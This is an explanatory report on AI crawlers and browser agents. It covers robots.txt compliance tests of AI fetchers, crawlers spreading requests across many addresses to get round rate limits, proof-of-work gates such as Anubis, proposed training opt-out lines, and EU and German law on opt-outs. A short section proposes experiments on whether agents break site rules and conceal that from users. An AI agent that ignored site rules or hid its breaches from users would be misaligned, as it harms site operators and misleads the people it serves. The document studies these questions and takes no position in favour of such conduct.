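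DataDome also found that 8.9% of a sample of Muse's requests reached pages it considers sensitive, such as logins, shopping carts, payment pages and forms. Forms received 81% of these requests, about eight times as many as login pages. This fits an assistant carrying out tasks for users, and the traffic's daily pattern also looked more like human activity than a scheduled crawl.

These numbers cover only the agents that DataDome recognises. Muse is relatively easy to spot, because 99.3% of its sampled requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Agents on home computers are harder to spot, so their true share may be higher. Comet's recorded traffic fell by 65% between July and September, which could mean that people used it less or that DataDome recognised it less often.

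The sites DataDome protects are not typical either. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, points out that DataDome's customers pay to filter automated traffic and may attract more of it than other sites. About 60% already use another filter, which removes some bots before DataDome can count them. AI requests to login pages on DataDome customers' sites rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026.

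Another security firm, HUMAN Security, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. Such growth is easier from a very small starting point. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, adds that training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic and that the industry has no standard way to measure bots. Neither firm's growth figures show how often agents break rules, because they include both agents that fill in forms with a site's approval and agents that do so against its terms.

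### Experiments on what agents choose to do

The closest experiment to a test of agents' choices studied search assistants, not browser agents. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about pages on two of their own websites and logged every request. Each address included a tag for the service, so they could attribute requests even when the fetcher used a browser's name. They started the runs between 15 September and 10 November 2026, and normally tested each condition at least three times.

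The table gives results for three companies' programming interfaces, which developers use to build the services into their own products. Retrying may help after a 500 error, a server failure, but is pointless after a 403 or 404.

| Service | Name in the request | Median requests per question | Read robots.txt? | Requests after a 500 | Requests after a 403 or 404 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No | 3–8 | 1 |
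| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | A browser on a Mac | 6 | No | 5–7 | 4–14 |

Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. When the researchers' server sent a Retry-After header, no service waited as long as the header specified. xAI's fetcher sent several requests at once even when nothing had gone wrong, so its multiple requests were not necessarily retries.

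Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers did not request robots.txt, and conclude that the two companies do not honour it. The test sites allowed every crawler to fetch every page, so the fetchers had no disallow rule to break. Not requesting the file makes obedience unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since another of the company's programs could read it and share the result. In Search Engine World's June test, ChatGPT did skip a disallowed page. OpenAI may have changed the fetcher since then, or the ChatGPT app may treat robots.txt differently from the programming interface.

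The experiment also provides little evidence about the models' own judgement. When a model requests a page, the fetcher's code can determine whether to read robots.txt, how many requests to send and whether to wait, so the model may never receive the site's rules. A browser agent could also miss a request to slow down, because browsers don't normally display the Retry-After header. An agent that works from screenshots would see an error page at most.

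Amazon's notice to Muse is different because it appears on the screen, where a model can read it and respond. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have already had browser agents carry out tasks on test sites, but they were studying how to recognise the agents. Few if any published experiments have measured:

- whether an agent with an ordinary task ever opens robots.txt or the site's terms without prompting;
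- whether it follows a rule that it has read;
- whether it stops, asks the user, looks for a permitted route or carries on when the rule blocks the task;
- whether it tells the user about the rule, especially after breaking it;
- how much the user's instructions change any of this.

Researchers could run a fairly simple test by asking an agent to find the cheapest kettle in an invented shop and putting that kettle on a page that robots.txt disallows. The rule would appear only in robots.txt in some runs and also in an on-screen notice in others, while control runs would have no rule. Some users could tell the agent to respect the shop's wishes, and others could tell it to get the lowest price whatever it takes. Researchers could then check the server log to see whether the agent opened the page, and its final message to see whether it mentioned the rule.

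Each version would need many runs, because an agent can make different choices each time. If an agent obeyed the rule in all 50 runs of one version, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Coding agents need a separate test because they can write a crawler instead of visiting pages themselves. For example, a user might ask for a program that collects a shop's prices every night, without mentioning robots.txt or a delay between requests. If the agent doesn't make the program check robots.txt, every run will ignore the file, and the user may not even know it exists. Researchers could measure this by giving coding agents many tasks like this, running the resulting programs against a test site, and counting how many read robots.txt, skip disallowed pages and wait between requests.

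## Rate limits, overloaded sites and the turn to blocking

Websites can ask crawlers to slow down as well as to stay away. But servers usually count requests separately for each IP address, so a crawler that uses thousands of addresses can overload a site without exceeding any limit. Wikimedia, open-source projects, libraries and news sites have reported heavy bot traffic, though few could show which companies sent it. Many now refuse requests instead of asking crawlers to slow down. Blocking has cut traffic sharply at some sites, but it also keeps out some readers, archives and researchers.

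### Why limits on each address fail

A site can ask bots to slow down in advance with a crawl-delay line, or as requests arrive with a 429 response and a Retry-After header. The Duke experiment and the tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that neither has much effect on AI programs that fetch pages for users.

A server can send a 429 only if it detects that one client has made too many requests. Suppose a site allows each address 50 requests an hour, and a crawler is set to make 400,000 an hour. From one address, it would reach the limit in less than half a second. From 10,000 addresses, it would make only 40 requests an hour from each, so the server would never send a 429 even though it would receive about 111 requests a second. Crawl-delay has the same weakness if each of the crawler's machines applies it separately.

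Lowering the limit doesn't help much when the requests are spread across many addresses. A site operator posting on the forum Hacker News as Symbiote described over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, about two each, all labelled as coming from the current version of Safari. A limit low enough to catch them would also refuse anyone who opened a third page. Symbiote suspected the requests came from hacked computers, because the addresses belonged to internet providers all over the world. This is one unverified account, and nothing in it links the requests to an AI company.

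Some sites could count requests by network instead. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) argues that ordinary rate limiting can no longer cope with modern crawlers, and develops ways to recognise groups of addresses from the same data centre. If the 10,000 addresses in the example were in 40 blocks of 250, each block would send 10,000 requests an hour and be easy to spot. This wouldn't work if the crawler used home connections, because each block might contain only one or two of its addresses among hundreds of ordinary households.

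### Wikimedia's figures

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published some of the most detailed figures on the load bots place on websites. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scrapers.

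That growth left less room for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. This doubled network traffic and filled a few of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour, so some readers had to wait for pages.

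Bots also use more server resources per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently read pages in regional data centres, so a popular article rarely has to come from the core data centre. Crawlers also read unpopular pages, which usually have to come from the core and take more resources to serve. Bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of this resource-intensive traffic. If the two figures cover the same requests, a bot's pageview was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive.

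A laboratory experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, suggests that crawlers also increase the work servers do for human visits. The share of requests that the cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic made up 25% of requests, and tripled when it made up all of them. For example, if that share were 10% with no AI traffic, the cache would miss 200 times in a mixture of 250 AI requests and 750 human ones. If the AI requests missed 30% of the time, as they would alone, they would account for 75 of those misses. The other 125 would come from human requests, whose miss rate would have risen from 10% to about 17%, presumably because the AI requests had pushed the pages people wanted out of the cache.

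Wikimedia has better evidence that the visitors were bots than that AI companies ran them. Its engineers noticed that most of the expensive traffic did not run JavaScript as a browser would. This separates simple programs from people fairly well, but doesn't show who runs the programs. Mueller and colleagues attributed most of the growth in requests to bots collecting training data "and other use cases", and heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* noted that the foundation did not name the operators. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore robots.txt and get round rate limits, and that several teams at one big company may collect the same data without the company realising.

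The JavaScript test would also miss better-disguised bots, so 65% is a minimum. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia later re-examined its traffic for March to August 2025 and found that a huge number of bots had posed as human readers in May and June. After the correction, human visits were about 8% lower than a year earlier.

In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB blamed Wikimedia for part of the problem. Developers can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which puts little strain on the servers, but Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Its policy asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. Even if the 144 million files averaged only one megabyte, a bot that obeyed would need almost 18 months to download them all.

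Mueller replied that scrapers also take content that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, and that companies want one tool that works on every website. The lack of a bulk image download may explain some of the demand for images, but it doesn't explain why crawlers also went through Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review pages.

Wikimedia has since moved from asking for compliance to enforcing it. It decided to slow down and then block programs that use generic names, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy*. In March 2026, about a third of requests to its programming interfaces still came from unidentified senders. Tweed (2026), in *Add support for new global API limits*, announced low limits for these senders and higher ones for programs that identify themselves, with exemptions for community-approved bots and some known clients. The higher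 limits give honest operators a reason to identify themselves, but the system won't stop a scraper with 10,000 addresses if each address gets its own limit.

The Wikimedia Foundation describes "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" in its 2026–27 annual plan and calls the change structural rather than temporary.

### Code hosts, libraries and smaller sites

Other sites have published less data, and it is often second-hand. The figures below for open-source projects come from OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies*, Pinggy's *AI crawlers cost more CPU than real traffic* and an unsigned article, *AI Web Crawlers Force Website Operators to Take Extreme Defensive Measures*. The last two rows come from the sites themselves, in PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) and Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026).

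| Site | Reported traffic or damage | Link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME, desktop software | 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours, of which 3% passed a test meant to stop bots | Weak: the test doesn't identify operators |
| KDE, desktop software | Its code host went offline | Weak: the requests came from Alibaba's addresses, and Alibaba rents servers as well as developing AI |
| Read the Docs, software manuals | Traffic fell from 800 to 200 gigabytes a day after it blocked AI crawlers | Fairly strong: it had to recognise the crawlers to block them |
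| PatronView, a database of donors | Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 pages a day | Fairly strong: the owner could single out the crawler and block it |
| Newswire, a news site | 12,396 AI bot requests in 11 days | Strong: a plugin compared the bots with their operators' published addresses or domain names |

The traffic with the clearest attribution was also the lightest. AI bots made fewer than 50 requests an hour to Newswire, which even a cheap server should handle. But Newswire is only one site, and the load depends on how many pages a site has and how much work the server does to generate each one.

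PatronView has 1.5 million pages. At 117,000 pages a day, or about 1.4 a second, Amazon's crawler could have read them all in 13 days. With a ten-second crawl-delay, it would have needed almost six months. The owner of a very large site can therefore set a delay too long for any crawler to keep a full copy of the site up to date, although a crawler could choose to read fewer pages.

Libraries and museums described similar trouble in a survey by GLAM-E Lab, *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*. The lab is a joint project at the University of Exeter and New York University that helps galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Many respondents noticed the growth in bots only when their online collections went down, according to the Engelberg Center, the lab's New York partner. The bots tended to arrive in short swarms, which daily averages can hide. For example, a swarm of 100,000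 requests in ten minutes is 167 a second, but only 1.2 a second averaged over the day.

The survey found that robots.txt did not effectively keep bots from overwhelming collections. The survey is weaker evidence about who was responsible, because some bots identified themselves but others hid their source, and some institutions had seen traffic grow since 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### Large laboratories or badly written software?

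Site operators mostly blame AI companies for the new traffic, according to the EFF. That is reasonable, since demand for training data grew over the same period. But the requests that overload a site may come from a small company, a student's script or a scraping firm that serves many kinds of customers. Petrillo and Müller say that newcomers often don't understand the damage they cause.

Code hosts are especially vulnerable to careless crawlers because a host may generate a separate page for each file in each saved version of a project. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 versions then has up to 10 million such pages, plus pages that compare versions. One standard command can copy the whole project, including its history, but a crawler that just follows links may request millions of pages for the same material. Some robots had a similar problem in 1994, when they got lost in endless trees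 of generated pages.

Judging by PatronView's logs, the large American laboratories are only part of the problem. On its worst reported day, PatronView received 3.6 million requests from what its owner calls Chinese bots, about 31 times the daily total for Amazon's crawler. The owner doesn't link that figure to a particular company, and a customer elsewhere may be using a server in China.

Still, the evidence supports blaming large AI companies, and not only bad software, for some of the load, though it does not establish what share. The Amazon crawler was declared, and Read the Docs could recognise the crawlers that had used three quarters of its bandwidth. AI companies may also buy text from scraping firms, in which case their demand causes traffic that never carries their names.

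This uncertainty also affects arguments about who should pay. *Mining the commons* argues that Wikipedia's donors are unwittingly subsidising AI companies' training. Donors do pay to serve bots, but Wikimedia's published figures don't show how much of that money benefits AI companies.

### What happened when sites stopped asking

Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, reported on 20 November that Bay City News, a local news organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, had found a way to block AI bots that ignored its request to stay off its site, Local News Matters.

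Before that, the newsroom could not see most of the problem because its Google Analytics set-up missed scrapers that don't run JavaScript. Bay City News Labs therefore planned to look at traffic at the hosting level and to work with Newspack, its publishing platform, and Cloudflare to decide which bots to admit. When it began tracking AI bots in July, it found that people clicked through from chatbots' summaries 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for appearances in Google search.

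The newsroom calls blocking a prisoner's dilemma because of those clicks. If every local outlet blocked AI bots, they might be able to negotiate payment together. If only one does, a chatbot can summarise a competitor's story instead, and the outlet that blocked loses the few readers chatbots send it without gaining any bargaining power.

Updating robots.txt can sometimes still cut AI bot traffic sharply. Known Agents' *How a Major Sports Publisher Cut AI Bot Traffic by 98% Overnight* describes a customer that got this result by disallowing a much fuller list of AI bots. The customer saw no meaningful rise in unidentified or human-looking traffic, so the crawlers apparently did not hide their identity and continue. Known Agents, whose product writes such files, presumably chose a successful customer to write about, but the case is compatible with Bay City's. An updated file removes only the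 load from crawlers that obey robots.txt and that the old file failed to name, which can be most of the load, or almost none if the traffic comes from scrapers that never read the file.

GNOME turned to Anubis, a program that makes each new visitor's browser solve a proof-of-work puzzle before it can see the site. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the server sends some text, and the browser has to guess numbers until one, combined with the text and run through a scrambling function, gives a result beginning with several zeros. If each digit of the result has 16 possible values, getting four zeros takes 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses on average, but the server can check the answer with one calculation.

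NobodyNada, another Hacker News commenter, explains that the visitor then gets a pass that works only for its address and for a limited number of requests. A crawler that changes address needs a new pass, so the server's limit on each address becomes useful again. Symbiote's visitor would have needed more than 500,000 passes.

Even that might not cost much. At one second of processor time each, 500,000 puzzles take about 139 hours, which comes to about $7 if a processor costs five cents an hour. The gate seems to work mainly because many scrapers can't run the puzzle or don't try. On GNOME's site, 97% of requests failed to pass, though some of those may have come from human readers who gave up or whose browsers would not run the script.

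Codeberg, a non-profit code host, reported by August 2025 that scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles it had introduced months earlier, according to Pinggy. A site can make the puzzles harder, but each extra zero means 16 times as much work for readers too. A phone that makes 50,000 tries a second needs 1.3 seconds on average for four zeros and 21 seconds for five. With five, about one in 20 readers using such a phone would wait over a minute. Some mobile visitors have reported waits of up to two minutes, according to *AI Web Crawlers Force Website Operators to Take Extreme Defensive Measures*.

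Network-level blocking uses a firewall or content delivery network to refuse a request before it reaches the site's own server, which saves most of the work of answering it. The owner still has to decide which crawlers to refuse, and the block can miss some of them. Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's blocking option and found that it missed even some crawlers that identify themselves.

Read the Docs reported one of the clearest savings, about $1,500 a month from a 75% fall in traffic, or roughly eight cents a gigabyte. News UK, which publishes The Times and The Sun, gives the share of traffic it blocks but not the savings. About 20% of its traffic over six months came from non-human visitors, and it blocked 6% of all traffic as malicious bots, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots*. That is about three in ten non-human visits, and the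 rest may include search crawlers that News UK wants.

Other publishers have reversed the usual approach and refuse every bot they have not approved. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) describes the same shift at the Journal. This approach also blocks new crawlers that no blocklist yet names, but the publisher needs a firewall to enforce it.

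### Who else gets blocked

Broader blocks affect more innocent people. Fedora, another open-source project, blocked all traffic from Brazil to its code host after narrower measures failed, so Brazilian developers lost access along with the scrapers. PatronView shows some visitors a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and only 0.24% solve it. Its owner says the bots don't try, but the figure doesn't distinguish bots from people who left without solving it.

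Some institutions in the GLAM-E survey moved collections behind logins, which hinders every reader, including people who don't want to create an account to look at one photograph. The writer Molly White, quoted in *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, fears that websites "will go too far in the anti-human direction" while trying to keep out AI scrapers.

Publishers have also begun limiting the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, because they fear that AI companies will copy articles from its collection. Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) found 382 news sites, 342 of them local, whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one bot linked to the Archive. Nieman Lab counted requests in robots.txt, although Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) calls them blocking, and a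 site that disallowed one of the bots might have allowed the others. The requests would restrict the Archive most if it honoured them, and would not stop a scraper that ignored robots.txt.

Researchers and small developers face a similar problem. Geneea, which keeps a copy of Wikimedia's database Wikidata, gave its bot a distinctive name and a contact address, as Wikimedia asks. The company reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the bot began receiving 429 responses anyway around the start of 2026. In Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), Tori Noble accepts that AI bots can take sites offline, but points out that journalists use scraping to investigate discrimination and find security flaws. A reporter with a short script is less likely to get through a firewall than a company that can pay for half a million home IP addresses.

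## Requests not to train AI on a site, and their force in law

Site owners can block a visiting program, but they can't control how its operator uses the pages it takes. If they want search engines and assistants to find their pages but don't want AI companies to train on them, they have to ask. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a shared line in robots.txt for making this request, and Anthropic, whose engineer wrote the proposal, had started adding support. Outsiders will struggle to check whether the companies keep these promises, because server logs show which pages a program took but not how its operator used them. The request has most legal force in the European Union, where a valid opt-out can make copying for AI training unlawful. In the United States, a judge has ruled that robots.txt is not a technical barrier that the law protects.

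### Why server logs can't settle it

Suppose two companies fetch the same pages from a site. One only adds them to a search index, and the other also trains a model on them. Their requests would look the same in the site's logs.

The shared line doesn't change this, because it is a request to limit how pages are used, not to stop fetching them. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the line, in the proposal's words, "is not a directive for crawling behavior". A crawler that collects text only for training may skip pages that have opted out, but it doesn't have to. A company could therefore fetch every page of such a site every day and still keep its promise. The San Diego and Chicago researchers and the Duke researchers both measured obedience by looking for requests that a crawler should not have made. That method doesn't work here, because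 the line doesn't rule out any requests.

### Earlier signals

DeviantArt, a website where artists share their work, introduced one of the first training opt-outs in November 2022. It consists of a tag in the page's code:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

A crawler has to download the page before it can see the tag. A server can also send the same words in a header when it delivers an image. Img2dataset, a free program for downloading image collections, skips images with this header by default, but users can turn that off with one setting.

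Owners can also use robots.txt to ask Google and Apple not to train AI on their sites, by disallowing Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes Google-Extended as a training control. Each name covers only one company, so owners have to learn about each new name.

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to develop a signal for everyone. One of the group's drafts, Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, adds a new kind of line to robots.txt, called Content-Usage. An owner could write:

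```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Most crawlers may fetch everything here, but the owner asks their operators not to train on anything outside the press kit. ExampleBot has its own group, so it ignores the asterisk group, including the request about training. The owner would have to repeat the Content-Usage lines in every group that names a crawler. A server can also avoid this problem by sending the preference as a header with each page.

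Under the draft, a preference applies only to pages that robots.txt lets the crawler fetch, so a disallowed page has no training preference. A crawler that obeys the file doesn't need one, because it won't fetch the page. But if an AI company gets the text some other way, the owner has stated no preference about training on it.

### The line proposed in October 2026

Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a different approach to the IETF on 30 October. It uses only the allow and disallow lines that robots.txt already has, but puts them under a name that stands for a purpose instead of a crawler. The last group in this invented file is the example from Kelley's draft:

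```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it may fetch everything except the drafts. But the last group's request to train only on the press kit applies to Anthropic, as it does to every other company. GPTBot should not fetch anything, even though the file allows OpenAI to train on the press kit. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that OpenAI has not said which rule it would follow if the shared line and a GPTBot rule conflict.

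Reusing old lines has the advantage that existing software can read them. Google's robots.txt parser discards lines it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson, so it would have to change before it could read Content-Usage. The new name also avoids repetition, because a site can state its preference to every company in one group of lines.

The asterisk group in robots.txt never applies to the new name. A site's owner therefore states no preference about training until they add a group for that name, even if the site already bans all robots.

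Kelley's draft has no official standing. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit such a document, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group has adopted the Content-Usage draft and another that defines the terms, but it had not yet considered Kelley's. It may adopt the draft, merge it into its own work or do neither. Cooper argues that the draft's status may not matter, because the line could become the usual way to refuse training if the largest companies read it and enough sites add it.

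### What each company has promised

| Company | When it will honour the line | How it will apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | To training only, with a separate control for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | As if the site had disallowed Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | To "foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has started | Not yet explained |
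| Meta | No commitment | – |

*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives the dates for the first four companies. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the shared line "an important step", but TechRadar reports that Meta hasn't promised to honour it. Meta had also planned to change its terms for business customers to give itself permission to crawl their sites. After complaints, it delayed the change to 20 November and removed training from the listed uses, without expressly ruling training out.

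The same line will have different effects at different companies. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, which is the use of a page's text in answers. An owner who refuses training through the shared line will therefore also keep the site's text out of grounding in Google's Gemini Apps. The owner can prevent this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, according to a post by Google's John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). But that would presumably also give Google permission to train on the site, so no combination of these lines lets an owner accept grounding but refuse training.

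OpenAI's wording may also be narrower than the draft's. The working group defines training as changing a generative model's learned parameters, which would include fine-tuning for a particular task. If OpenAI uses "foundational" to mean only the initial, broad stage of training, it could honour the line and still fine-tune a model on the site's text. OpenAI has said it will publish details when it implements the signal.

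Microsoft will stop treating the NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, according to Sasson's and Schwartz's summaries of its announcement. (Abu-Fadel gives 1 February, which is when Microsoft starts honouring the new preferences.) A site can lose its old protection sooner, because Microsoft disregards all the old tags on a site once it detects either new preference anywhere on it. For example, if an owner with 10,000 tagged pages tries the new page-level setting on one of them after 1 February, the other 9,999 lose their protection.

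As a workaround, sites that still use the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference in Microsoft's Bing Webmaster Tools from 15 December 2026. The preference lasts until 30 September 2027.

### Defaults, old copies and bought data

Publishers have objected to both the proposal and the way the companies introduced it. Alex Springer is technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers that develops standards. Abu-Fadel reports that he called the companies' backing of a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out.

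The second objection depends partly on interpretation, because a site without the new group has stated no preference. But in practice, a company that wants the text will probably treat silence as permission. EU law also lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, so rewording the draft wouldn't change the default there.

The line also doesn't cover text that companies have already collected. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, too, a new preference applies only after a crawler has fetched the updated robots.txt and fetched the page again. If a company copied an article in 2024 and the site opts out in February 2027, the company could still train a model on the 2024 copy in 2028 without breaking its promise.

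Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for online publishers, called the line "window dressing". He pointed out that the companies have not promised to stop buying text from scrapers or using Common Crawl. Springer says it can be easier for companies to get publishers' content with free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel than to license it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*).

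This is the most serious objection, but the companies could mostly answer it without changing the draft, by promising to check the preference line in robots.txt for all training text, whatever its source. Robots.txt is public, so a company that buys an article can still look up what the site's owner wanted. Common Crawl also archives robots.txt files alongside its pages, so a company can find the preference that applied when CCBot visited.

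Cooper's main complaint is that the proposal leaves out search. The working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft run nearly the whole search market, so they could have offered site owners a simple way to allow search but refuse training. Google introduced a separate opt-out from AI answers in its search results in response to an order from Britain's competition regulator. At launch the opt-out covered only whole domains, but Google must offer it for individual pages by 3 March 2027, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

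### How to test whether a company obeyed

The easiest way to test whether a model was trained on a page is to ask a chatbot about it, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model learned the information in training or looked it up. In the canary-page study, chatbots repeated planted details that they could have looked up when asked. To test for training, researchers have to turn off web access and use a model trained after the company could have collected the page. They may have to wait many months for such a model.

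Planted text is more informative if the researchers choose it at random. Wei, Wang and Jia described a version of this test in 2024. An owner generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one and keeps the other 999 secret. Once a new model is available, the owner measures how predictable each string is to the model. If the model was not trained on the published string, that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable. The owner therefore knows the probability of a false accusation, which few other tests provide.

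Planted text is hard to detect because models memorize little of what appears only a few times in their training data. Wei and colleagues could reliably detect random strings in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, only if the strings had appeared at least 90 times. In another 2024 experiment, *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in books and trained a smaller model on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, and they detected longer ones repeated 1,000 times with a score of only 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AI developers also commonly remove repeated text before training, which would delete many planted strings.

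Researchers use membership inference to try to determine whether a model was trained on an ordinary document, with nothing planted in it. Most methods look for text that the model predicts unusually well. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several of these methods on models with public training data and found that they barely beat guessing in most cases. Some earlier tests had seemed to work because the documents outside the training data were newer, so the tests were detecting the date of the text instead of whether the model had been trained on it.

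A weak test can still be useful if an owner applies it to many pages with a proper control. The shared line makes this possible because it works by folder. Suppose an owner writes 2,000 similar new pages and randomly puts half in a folder that allows training and half in one that refuses it. Suppose also that the test flags 8% of pages a model has trained on and 5% of pages it hasn't. The expected results would be:

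| What the company did | Flagged pages, training allowed | Flagged pages, training refused |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the line | 80 | 50 |
| Trained on both folders | 80 | 80 |
| Trained on neither folder | 50 | 50 |

If the company trained on both folders and the pages are independent, chance would produce a gap of 30 or more only a little over 1% of the time. A gap that large would therefore be decent evidence that the company obeyed the line. If the model predicted both folders equally well, the result would be harder to interpret, because the company might have ignored the line or bought a copy of the site from a scraper that took everything. Both kinds of predictability test also need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many companies don't provide for their main models.

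An audit could answer the question directly. For each document in the training data, the auditor would need to know where the copy came from, when the company obtained it and what the site's robots.txt contained at the time. The auditor could then check whether the company's filter had removed the pages that opted out. This is the most reliable method if the records are complete, but it requires the company's cooperation or a legal order. None of the four companies has offered such an audit as part of its support for the shared line.

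### What EU law requires

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right "in an appropriate manner". For online material, a machine-readable opt-out can meet this requirement. European courts have so far treated AI training as a form of text and data mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). Copying a work for AI training despite a valid opt-out can therefore be infringement.

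The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these opt-outs. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show that they meet this requirement. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also commit to following other machine-readable opt-outs that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically up to date and widely used by copyright owners.

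The shared line's status under the code is unclear. The line appears in robots.txt, but RFC 9309 covers only instructions about crawling, and the line isn't one. Until the IETF adopts it, its status may depend on how many copyright owners use it. Mueller says the proposal is consistent with the code, and a company that has publicly promised to honour the line would find it awkward to argue that it doesn't count.

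The code also only partly solves the bought-data problem. Its robots.txt commitment covers crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has others run on its behalf. It doesn't seem to cover a company's use of an archive that somebody else compiled for general use, such as Common Crawl's.

Signing the code is voluntary. Cooper says most of the largest American and European model companies have signed, but Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still meet the AI Act's own duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

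This enforcement is unlikely to help an individual website much. The AI Act's preamble says that regulators will check whether a company has a suitable policy, without assessing its training data work by work. An owner who believes a company ignored an opt-out can complain to the company or sue it in a national court. The Act also requires each provider to publish a summary of its training data, which owners can use as evidence. The Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. But a company may have scraped a listed site before the site opted out.

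### The Hamburg rulings on machine-readable opt-outs

A German case has tested what form an opt-out must take. LAION, a non-profit AI research group, built a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. While building it, LAION downloaded a picture by photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency whose website terms prohibited automated downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement.

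Hamburg's regional court ruled against him in September 2024, relying on a separate exception for scientific research, as Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* explains. Copyright owners can't opt out of that exception, so the court did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable. It suggested in passing that a sentence in plain language might count as machine-readable, since AI can now understand one.

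The higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the court accepted the research exception but also relied on the general exception for text and data mining. The court therefore had to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out. It held that they were not, because software had to be able to process an opt-out automatically, and Kneschke had not shown that software could process a plain-language sentence this way in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture.

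The date of the download matters because the language models of 2026 can easily read a website's terms. A court that applied the same test to a recent download might accept an opt-out written in those terms, even though it failed for a download in 2021. But finding and interpreting every site's terms would take a crawler much more computing power than reading robots.txt, and a court might not consider it reasonable to require that.

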